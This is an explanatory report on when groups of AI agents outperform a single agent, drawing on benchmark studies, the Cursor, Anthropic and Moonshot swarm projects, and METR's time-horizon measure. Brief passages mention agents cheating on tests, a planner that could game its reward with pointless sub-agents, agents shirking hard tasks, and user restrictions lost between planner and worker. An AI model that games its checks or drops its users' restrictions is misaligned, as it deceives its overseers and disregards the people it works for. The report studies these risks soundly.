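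The researchers treat the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement "within known task regimes". Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 54% for a model based only on the language model's general capability. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the ones used for fitting, and the researchers acknowledge that predicting scores on a new kind of task is difficult.

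The fit is modest, explaining 37.3% of the variation in scores in cross-validation (R² = 0.373). A much simpler model that includes only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so all the measurements of how agents coordinate add very little.

The location of the threshold is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the first number in the formula, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second number, 0.236, which makes extra agents less useful as P rises, was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that allowed for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The single agent's score remained a significant predictor in that test, but this shows only that groups tend to score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher, which does not establish a threshold.

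Chance could also produce part of the pattern. If a single agent scores unusually well by luck, any group will look worse by comparison. Each configuration on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench covered only 20 tasks, so its score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

The benchmarks include exceptions to the 45% threshold. Decentralised groups beat the single agent's 62.9% on WorkBench, and centralised groups fell short of its 34.4% on Terminal-Bench. A high single-agent score is a reason to expect less from a group, since there is less to improve, but how well the work divides seems to matter more than whether the score is above 45%.

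### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times, hybrid groups 5.1 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents got 17 times as many tasks wrong.

The difference in failure rates was much smaller. Independent groups failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%. Centralised groups failed 53.7%, almost the same as single agents. Error amplification had no clear effect on scores once the statistical model included the other measurements.

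The ranking still makes sense, because the independent arrangement joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. One agent's mistake therefore went straight into the result, whereas a planner had a chance to notice it. Central checking also reduced an error directly related to context, the failure to use information established earlier in the task. The rate of this error was 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline, 8.3% for centralised groups and 24.1% for independent ones, so separate windows alone did not prevent it.

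Extra communication also led to failures such as misread messages or conflicting assignments. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in centralised groups and 12.4% in hybrid ones, which had the most complicated rules for which agents could communicate with each other.

### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela removed tools from the comparison and controlled only how many tokens the models could use for thinking. Their questions required linking several facts, such as who founded a company and where that person was born. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on two sets of such questions.

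The single agent got the whole thinking budget. The closest group equivalent was a sequential one, in which a planner split the question into steps, each worker received the plan and the previous workers' outputs, and a final agent gave the answer. In a debate, two agents answered and criticised each other. The table shows average accuracy over all the models and both sets of questions:

| Thinking budget in tokens | Single agent | Sequential group | Debate |
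|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, the models barely reasoned, and the groups' lead came mostly from Gemini, for which the budget is a guide rather than a strict limit. On one set of questions, the sequential group with Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 320 thinking tokens at this setting, while the single agent used 84.

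At larger budgets the single agent did at least as well on average, often with less computation, because agents did not have to use the whole budget. On one set of questions with a budget of 10,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B used about 1,300 tokens alone and 4,100 in a debate, and scored slightly higher alone. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the ordinary single agent on the harder questions at every budget, by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Prompting the single agent to weigh several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

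With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential group missed, and the group correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final answer. Most of the group's failures therefore happened earlier. The workers followed up more people and places than the single agent did and drifted from the question.

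### Damaging the single agent's context

Tran and Kiela had predicted that a group would catch up if the single agent could not use its context properly. To test this, they damaged the text that Qwen3-30B worked from in four ways, with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens:

- **Random substitutions.** The single agent led when 30% of the tokens were wrong, but the sequential group was clearly better at 70%.
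- **Masked words.** The result was similar, with the group ahead only at the heaviest setting.
- **Deletions.** The single agent led at mild damage and kept a small lead at the heaviest.
- **Irrelevant sentences on a similar topic.** Both did worse, and the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

This supports the prediction in principle, but it is weak evidence about long histories. The paper's main text describes damage to the context, but its detailed procedure damages only the model's own reasoning, just before the model answers. Replacing 70% of a model's words at random is also unlike what happens in a long history. The irrelevant sentences are the closest match to what fills an agent's history, and they did not give the group a lead.

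### Which jobs can be divided

The results so far suggest that groups do best on divisible work, but a user needs some way to recognise it. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, propose drawing the job as a graph. Each step is a point, with an arrow to any later step that would go clearly worse without its result. A bridge is an arrow whose removal would split the graph into two unconnected parts. Different agents can work on the two parts, and the bridge represents the message that passes between them.

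Suppose an agent has to choose between two suppliers:

1. Read supplier A's price list.
2. Read A's discount rules for the products on that list (needs step 1).
3. Calculate A's total price (needs steps 1 and 2).
4. Read supplier B's price list.
5. Read B's discount rules for the products on that list (needs step 4).
6. Calculate B's total price (needs steps 4 and 5).
7. Recommend the cheaper supplier (needs steps 3 and 6).

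The arrows from step 3 to step 7 and from step 6 to step 7 are bridges. Removing them separates the task into steps 1 to 3, steps 4 to 6, and step 7. Two workers can each price one supplier and send the planner a single number.

Dividing the job this way also reduces the amount of text the agents read. Suppose each step adds one unit of text, and an agent rereads its whole history at every step. A single agent rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 units. Each of the two workers rereads 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 units, and the planner reads 2 results, for a total of 8. Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting a job at a bridge never increases this total, if the whole graph is known in advance and the agents don't compact their histories.

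If supplier B offers to match A's prices, step 6 also needs step 1. This extra arrow connects the two halves a second time, so removing any single arrow no longer separates them, and the graph has no bridges left. A worker that prices B without A's list will get the wrong total, and nothing in its own window will reveal the mistake.

Yuan and colleagues describe a real case of this, in which agents had to build a version of Doom that would run on a simulated processor. The group's plan didn't mention that the build settings depended on the simulator's memory layout. One agent kept adjusting settings that were not the problem, another kept rebuilding and testing the program, and neither could make progress.

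### Testing the dependency graph

An agent does not know the graph when it starts. The researchers' own method, SAIGE, tries to predict bridges as the work proceeds and starts a sub-agent only where it expects one. Agents look up one another's results when they need them. The comparison also included three more generic methods for organising groups. All groups had at most four agents, and sub-agents could not start sub-agents of their own. The table shows scores out of 100 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

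| Method | Terminal Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 53.6 |
| TDAG | 71.5 | 47.4 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
| DynTaskMAS | 68.3 | 44.2 | 53.4 | 65.9 |
| Graph-of-Agents | 67.5 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 52.7 |
| SAIGE | 75.5 | 49.2 | 55.2 | 71.8 |

The first two benchmarks cover command-line tasks and writing whole software packages, where later steps often depend on much earlier ones. The generic groups lost 5 to 9 points on Terminal Bench. The other two cover research reports and everyday assignments, which divide more easily, and most groups gained on them. SAIGE gained 18 points on the everyday assignments, the largest difference in the table.

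The pattern was similar with GPT-5.6 Luna. SAIGE lost 2 points on Terminal Bench but raised the score on everyday assignments from 62.3 to 74.4, a large gain given that the single agent was already well above 45. The score counts how many requirements the result meets, so it is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' success rates, but the gain is another reason not to treat their threshold as general.

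The study reports token use but does not hold it equal between SAIGE and the single agent. On everyday assignments, the two read about the same amount (185 million and 189 million tokens), so extra reading cannot explain SAIGE's gain. On research reports, SAIGE wrote 20 million tokens and the single agent wrote 7 million, so some of SAIGE's 4-point lead there could come from the extra writing and thinking.

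Failed runs offer some evidence that context was part of the reason. In coding tasks, agents in groups more often got stuck waiting for one another. In research and everyday tasks, single agents more often stopped before finishing, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to losing track as the context grew. They inferred this from the records of low-scoring runs and did not test it by shortening the context.

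SAIGE's results also depend on more than finding the right places to split. On everyday assignments, it identified bridges about as well overall as TDAG, with fewer false alarms, but scored 12 points higher. Some of that lead came from letting agents look up results on demand, without which SAIGE's score fell from 71.8 to 66.2.

SAIGE scored highest on everyday assignments with a limit of four agents. It scored 62.5 with up to two agents, 69.3 with three, 71.8 with four, 67.3 with five and 64.0 with six. The average task had 2.82 bridges, which would divide it into just under four parts. Six agents read nearly twice as much text as four but scored lower. Allowing sub-agents to start their own sub-agents also lowered the score. The researchers chose four after pilot experiments, so some of the peak may reflect tuning, but the decline on either side is large.

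### What short messages cost

These comparisons change several things at once, including the plan, the number of agents and the length of their contexts. Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of replacing a full history with a short message. In both versions of their experiment, a planner divided the task into the same subtasks, and the limit on total steps was the same. In one version, each subtask began with the complete history of the earlier ones, while in the other, a separate worker began each subtask with only a short message from the previous worker.

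The table shows how many percentage points were gained or lost by switching to short messages:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts in a table) | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common-sense checks | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, strict requirements | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
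| WorkBench (office tasks) | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The first three tasks need little information from earlier workers. In a household task, for example, one worker finds an object and the next only has to know where it is. Short messages helped all three models there, but the strongest model gained little. WorkBench needs exact identifiers, times and email addresses from earlier steps, and short messages hurt every model. A travel plan that must satisfy an overall budget and every hotel's rules also needs details from the whole history. Short messages lowered the strongest model's score by 23 points on that task, although they helped the two weaker models.

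This fits the researchers' prediction that stronger models gain less from a shorter context and lose more from missing details. But the researchers themselves judged how much information each task needed, and Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model they tested, is far weaker than the leading models. The benefit to strong models may be even smaller than the table suggests. On household tasks, Qwen3.5-27B scored 89.5% as a group and 87.2% with the planner's subtasks and a full history, but a single agent working without a plan scored 90.3%. The short messages therefore recovered most, but not all, of the 3.1 points lost by dividing the task into subtasks.

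Yu and colleagues tested whether missing information does harm by removing useful details from the messages. On household tasks, leaving out the object's location and condition lowered the strongest model's score from 89.5% to 84.3%. The loss was small for such important details, probably because the next worker could search for the object again. In a shopping task, keeping only the product's name lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 30.3% to 22.5%.

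*PACE* includes a harsher test, in which agents cannot look anything up. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. They all saw the evidence favouring a wrong candidate, but the evidence favouring the right one was split among them. A single model given all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The five agents, debating with split evidence, used about 23,600 tokens and chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

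The main problem was what the agents told each other. Every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of cases, and an agent that favoured the wrong candidate almost never changed its choice when the other four agreed with it. The model was again Llama 3.1 8B, and a better one would probably share more. Still, the test shows how a group can hold all the evidence it needs and fail because its members have no information about which parts the others lack.

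### From short benchmarks to long projects

Most of these tasks were short enough for a single agent to keep its whole history. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent finished in about seven turns on average. No agent can keep its whole history on a project of many millions of tokens, so the choice is between one agent that loses information in summaries or notes and several that lose it in messages. None of the five studies isolates that comparison. Their results may therefore overstate how well a single agent would do on long projects, especially where progress is recorded only in the context.

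Comparing one agent with several at equal computation is the right way to test whether coordination itself helps, but users sometimes care more about speed. Ten agents can read ten parts of a codebase at the same time. A user with a deadline might accept twice the cost, or a slightly worse result, to finish in a day instead of a week. These experiments scored the quality of the result and gave no credit for finishing sooner.

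These results are also unlikely to hold unchanged for much larger groups. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents. With one of Google's models, scores peaked at seven agents, and with a stronger one the benefit levelled off or reversed sooner. They estimate that the number of turns grows with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so ten agents would take 157 turns, compared with seven for one agent. This assumes that larger groups communicate in the same way as small ones. A project can instead have most workers receive messages only from one planner, so the formula is a poor guide to swarms of hundreds of agents.

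The best number of agents should also depend on the project. Four agents suited tasks with about three bridges, but a large software project may have dozens of modules that agents can write separately once they agree on how the modules connect. It may also have more hidden dependencies, and a mistake in the agreed connections could affect every module. The lesson most likely to hold at larger scale is therefore that adding agents helps where the work has few connections and does harm where a worker needs details that its assignment omits.

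Unlike the debating agents, agents on a shared project can read one another's files and so recover facts that a message left out. This may not work for a user's restrictions, and none of the five studies tracked whether a restriction the user gave the planner reached every worker.

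## What large groups of agents have built

Controlled experiments have mostly tested small groups of agents on short tasks. The main evidence on projects too large for one context window comes from companies that had dozens or hundreds of agents work on one piece of software and then described the result. These projects are much longer than any benchmark task, but most of the accounts describe a single attempt, and the companies sell the models or tools they used.

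### The disagreement of 2025

In June 2025, two AI companies published seemingly opposite advice one day apart. One of them, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told developers not to build multi-agent systems. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), its co-founder Walden Yan explained the advice by comparing delegation to a game of telephone. He gave the example of building a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. If one agent builds the background and another builds the bird, neither sees the other's choices about style and movement, so the parts may not fit together.

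Yan wanted agents to share their full histories instead of short messages, according to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of his argument. That would prevent many misunderstandings, but sub-agents would lose their main advantage, which is short contexts.

Anthropic described a research system in which Claude Opus 4 planned the work and several Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents searched for information in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that the system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test graded by a language model. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent by Anthropic's estimate, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

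The two companies were thinking about different kinds of work. Research agents mostly read, and two that read different sources rarely interfere with each other. But two coding agents can each write reasonable code that does not work with the other's.

In April 2026, Cognition changed its position and wrote that "a narrower class works", meaning systems in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. One example is an agent that reviews Devin's code, starting with none of Devin's history and looking only at the changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58% of them severe.

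Cognition believes the reviewer does well partly because its context is short. This is plausible, but Cognition gives no figure for a reviewer with the full history, so the benefit may come from the second look instead. The short context also leaves the reviewer unaware of what the user asked for, so Devin has to filter its suggestions to avoid doing unwanted work or disobeying the user.

Cognition also lets one Devin manage others. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinator that divides a large task among agents, each working on a separate virtual machine, then resolves conflicts between their results. Cognition still considers it an open problem how one agent can pass on a discovery that should change what the others are doing.

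### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked at what goes wrong in groups. They studied 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent systems and, with the help of six expert annotators, sorted the failures into 14 types:

- **Problems in the set-up:** disobeying the task, disobeying an assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and not recognising when to stop.
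- **Problems between agents:** restarting a conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning.
- **Problems in checking:** stopping too early, checking too little, and checking incorrectly.

Repeated steps were the most common type of failure, at about one in six. Lost conversation history accounted for only about 3% of failures, and withheld information and ignored input together for less than 3%. This suggests that lost context was a minor problem in these systems, although an agent may repeat a step because it has lost the record of doing it. Better prompts and a different division of roles raised success by at most 15.6 percentage points.

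The systems ran on models from the time of GPT-4o, and their agents usually shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private context. Several of the 14 failure types, such as losing a shared conversation, cannot occur among these agents. Others get worse, including failing to ask for clarification and distorting the scope of an assignment. New failures also appear, such as an agent never finding out that another agent has an ability it needs.

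### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor, which sells a coding tool, published the results of a much larger experiment. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, describes how hundreds of agents built a web browser from scratch in close to a week, writing more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files.

Cursor's first method for coordinating agents failed. All agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before editing. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or edited the file without acquiring it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

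Cursor then dropped the lock and rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making the whole program work.

In the version that built the browser, agents had separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether the project should continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin wrote that the system still needed these fresh starts to prevent drift.

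The browser ran but rendered pages imperfectly. Willison (2026) notes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the published code at first failed automated checks and had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, he built the browser and opened Google's home page and his own blog. Both were legible and looked mostly right, with faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button.

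Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that the agents ran for the whole week without human intervention. Before this final run, people had tried and rejected two ways of organising the agents and had spent a lot of time adjusting prompts.

The same system also spent more than three weeks replacing one user-interface framework with another in Cursor's own code, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed early automated checks, but Lin said it still needed careful human review.

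### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000.

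The 100,000-line compiler can build a working version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents that wrote it had no internet access.

An average session read about a million tokens in total, including repeated readings of the same history, so its context at any one time was usually much smaller. At ten tokens per line, the finished code alone would fill a million-token window, so no agent could have read all of it and still had room to work. Each session started with an empty context and relied on progress files, the code and the tests.

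Carlini used no planner. Agents claimed tasks by creating small lock files. This was similar to Cursor's failed first design, but it worked here, perhaps partly because each task had its own file and agents did not have to queue to edit a single list. There were also hundreds of separate failing tests, so each agent could choose a different one.

The 16 agents could no longer divide up the work when they began compiling the Linux kernel, which is effectively one very large test. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by writing a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault probably lay in those files, so agents could work on different bugs.

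The agents wrote the code, but Carlini intervened at a decisive point. He also assigned some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code, and added stricter automated checks when new features kept breaking old ones. He wrote that he put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

Carlini lists several things the agents did not finish:

- The compiler relies on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on one type of processor. Its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32.
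- Its assembler and linker, which produce the final program file, still had bugs.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC with all optimisations turned off.
- It cannot build every project, so it is not a full replacement for an ordinary compiler.

He tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and fixes often broke features that already worked. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). In a passage that Willison quotes, Lattner calls it a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce.

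Both projects had unusually clear goals. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) points out that browsers and compilers have detailed public specifications, and that the compiler also had comprehensive tests. Most software projects have neither, and their requirements may exist only in conversations with a user.

### Rebuilding SQLite

In mid-2026, Cursor compared its January swarm with a redesigned one. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports that both had to build SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the source code, its tests, a working copy or the internet.

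Cursor graded the results using a test suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents did not know the suite existed. Cursor also inspected the code afterwards for cheating and for signs that the agents had neglected features outside the tests.

Each swarm attempted the task with four combinations of models. In two of them, a single model, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5, both planned the work and carried it out. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 planned the work, and Composer 2.5, Cursor's cheaper coding model, carried it out.

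After four hours, the new swarm's databases answered 73% to 85% of queries correctly, while the old swarm's answered 11% to 77%. The new swarm did better with every combination of models, and all four of its databases later reached 100%. The old swarm also reached 100% with Claude Fable 5 as planner, so the redesign was not always necessary to finish the job.

The difference was clearest with Grok 4.5:

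| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cursor paused it before two hours | 80% after four hours |
| Saved changes in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same part of a file in incompatible ways. The old swarm had more conflicts than saved changes, and 1,173 agents had edited its most contested file. The swarm's 54 packages included three for SQL, the language of database queries, which suggests planners had assigned the same work more than once.

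The old swarm also wrote far more code for no better result. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, its database engine took 64,305 lines, while the new swarm's took 9,908. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner, the old swarm's engine took 19,013 lines and scored 97%, while the new swarm's took 4,645 lines and scored 100%.

A score of 100% does not mean the agents recreated all of SQLite. The tests check whether queries return the right answers, not whether the database is fast or survives a power cut. The smallest engine has fewer than six lines of code per page of the manual, so it may well lack features the tests do not cover. SQLite's source code is also public, and the models may have seen it in training even though they could not look it up.

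The results seem to come from one run per combination. Cursor had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but it went into "runaway spirals" with the existing prompts, and Cursor had no time to adjust them, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. The new design therefore does not work with every strong model without further tuning.

### What Cursor changed

Because the agents have separate contexts, one can contradict a decision it doesn't know another has made. Many of Cursor's changes address this problem.

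The simplest change is to give each decision a single owner. Planners now make design decisions instead of leaving them to workers, and must ensure that the same question isn't decided in two parts of the project. They record decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision links to the document, and software checks that these links are valid. If two planners contradict each other without realising it, another agent reconciles the documents, and the links show which code is affected.

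Cursor also wanted agents to be able to change central parts of the program, which they tended to avoid doing, so it now lets an agent break other agents' code if it leaves a comment explaining the change. When the affected code fails to compile, the agent working on it follows the error to the comment, whereas it would have had to think to check ordinary notes.

When changes conflict, a neutral agent now merges them. Cursor had removed a similar role in January because it had become a bottleneck and workers seemed able to handle conflicts themselves. Lin now writes that workers are bad at this and tend to either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Agents can also flag files that have grown too large, and the system then blocks further changes to a flagged file until another agent has split it.

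Several kinds of reviewer look for mistakes before other work depends on them. Some see a worker's full history, some only its output, and some only the code. Cursor also varied the models, because reviewers that differ are less likely to miss the same error. Lin suspects that review greatly improved the results.

The agents maintain a shared folder of notes called the Field Guide. Every new agent automatically receives the guide's index page. The page has a line limit, so agents have to choose what is worth keeping. Lin calls this an early experiment.

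Cursor also wrote its own system for storing changes, which can handle about 1,000 per second. That speed cannot explain the new swarm's result with Grok 4.5, because the swarm saved a change only about once every seven seconds. Cursor did not test the other improvements separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

### What the work cost

The new swarm's four runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565. The cheapest run used Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, and the most expensive used GPT-5.5 for everything.

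| | Planners | Workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | $928 | $411 | $1,339 |
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $1,192 | $9,373 | $10,565 |

Planning cost about the same in both, so nearly all of the difference came from the workers. In every run, workers used at least 69% of the tokens. Lin concludes that a large project needs the best models only at a few moments, such as when dividing up the work and making design decisions.

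Using cheap workers does not always make a run cheap. Planning with Claude Fable 5 cost slightly less than planning with Claude Opus 4.8, although Fable 5's price per token was about twice as high. But the workers in the Fable 5 run used several times as many tokens, and the whole run cost substantially more.

Cursor did not say what the browser cost, but it was probably far more expensive. Lin mentions trillions of tokens, and even at Claude Fable 5.2's cached price of $0.20 per million, one trillion would cost $200,000.

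### Whether shorter contexts explain the results

Lin suspects that swarms can take on large projects more because of "context efficiency" than because agents work in parallel. A single agent has to keep track of the overall goal, its position in the project and the details of its current task. In a swarm, a planner never writes code, so details do not fill its context, and a worker can use its whole context for one small piece of the project.

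The SQLite experiment does not test this idea, because both the old and new swarms divided their contexts between planners and workers. Their results still differed greatly, so the comparison is better evidence that coordination matters once the contexts are separate.

Testing the idea would require a single agent that does the same job with compaction and notes, on a similar budget. Cursor published no graded result for such an agent. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 "on their own" but graded those runs only informally. "On their own" may also just mean that one model filled both roles, as Lin describes the GPT-5.5 swarm.

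Another test would be to run the same planners and workers one at a time. If short contexts are what matters, the result should be about as good but take longer. If the result is much worse with the same total computation, working in parallel must have some other benefit.

Other explanations fit the evidence too. A swarm makes many attempts, uses a lot of computation and checks its work repeatedly, all of which could help even if a single agent had an unlimited context window. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells both a tool for running agents and the worker model used in its cheapest combination of models.

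### Kimi's trained swarm

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* that developers would soon stop relying on prompts alone to coordinate agents. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did so with the open-weight model it describes in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). According to an announcement that Willison quotes, the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents, which together make up to 1,500 tool calls.

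Moonshot trained only the planner. The sub-agents were earlier copies of the model that did not change during training. If everything had learned at once, it would have been hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad plan or from a sub-agent's mistake. The planner's reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × reward for starting sub-agents + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + quality of the final result

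The first part encourages the planner to delegate, because otherwise it tends to end up doing everything alone. But a planner could collect this reward by starting many pointless sub-agents, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, which left only the reward for the final result.

Moonshot limited the length of a run by counting "critical steps", which measure how long the work takes when sub-agents run in parallel:

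critical steps = sum over all stages of (planner's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the planner takes one step to start 100 sub-agents, of which 99 take 10 steps and one takes 15. This counts as 16 critical steps, although the agents took 1,006 steps in total. The measure is useful when speed matters, but not for comparing the cost of a swarm with that of a single agent.

The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, while the same model working alone scored 60.6%. However, the single agent automatically failed any question that outgrew its window of 256,000 tokens. Moonshot also tested a single agent that deleted its history whenever it became too long:

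| Method | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| Single agent, no way past the limit | 60.6% |
| Single agent that deletes its history | 74.9% |
| Swarm | 78.4% |

Deleting the single agent's history accounts for 14.3 of the 17.8 points by which the swarm beat the plain single agent. So Lin may be right that context is the main obstacle, at least on this kind of task, but a single agent could overcome most of it with a crude method. The remaining 3.5-point lead is based on one run of each method and is not adjusted for the swarm's extra computation. A single agent that writes summaries might have narrowed the gap further, but Moonshot did not report a BrowseComp score for one.

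According to *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?*, a review on the AI platform Hugging Face, another open-weight model, Qwen3.5, had a reported score of 78.6% with the same deletion method and no swarm. This shows that a model can reach this level without a swarm, though Qwen3.5 may be better at searching.

Parallel work more clearly improved speed. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts into a table, the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent and raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%. On Moonshot's own test, which includes reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%. Moonshot designed that test for swarms, and neither comparison includes results for a single agent that could clear its history.

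### Groups of a thousand agents

Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents, the largest number in a developer's description of a current model, but gives no task, success rate or cost. The statement shows that the model can start and manage that many agents, but not that a thousand do better than fifty.

A group of this size runs into the planner's own context limit. If 1,000 sub-agents each return a 2,000-token report, the reports add up to 2 million tokens, twice the planner's window. Adding 25 sub-planners would solve this. Each would read 40 reports, or 80,000 tokens, and return one 2,000-token report, so the main planner would read only 50,000 tokens. But every finding would pass through two rounds of shortening instead of one. If each round kept 95% of the important facts, about 90% would reach the main planner.

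Instructions also have to pass down to the workers, and none of these projects measured how well they were preserved. Cursor forbade its agents to use SQLite's source code and enforced this by withholding the code and cutting off the internet. Carlini's agents ran with permission checks turned off, in isolated containers where they could do little damage. These precautions were sensible, but with them in place, a restriction lost between planner and worker would rarely have had visible consequences. The projects are therefore much better evidence that large groups of agents can finish software than that they follow a user's rules while doing it.

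## How measured autonomy has grown, and what that says about the limits

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the best public models could complete tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. The largest common context window stayed at about a million tokens throughout. If window size capped what agents can do, task length should have levelled off over that period. The strength of this evidence against a cap depends on what METR's hours measure and on whether agents do as well at ordinary work.

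### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works as follows:

1. **Human times.** METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
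2. **Agent runs.** The agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. **Fitted curve.** METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

4. **Horizon.** The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%.

Here α is higher for better agents, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has odds of 1 to 2 (33%) on a 54-hour task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a task of 6 hours and 45 minutes.

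The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

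METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many workers could split them up. The same reasoning applies to a search through 10 million words, so a large amount of text doesn't by itself make a task long. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent doing this kind of task has to keep track of its own work.

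### From one hour to 27

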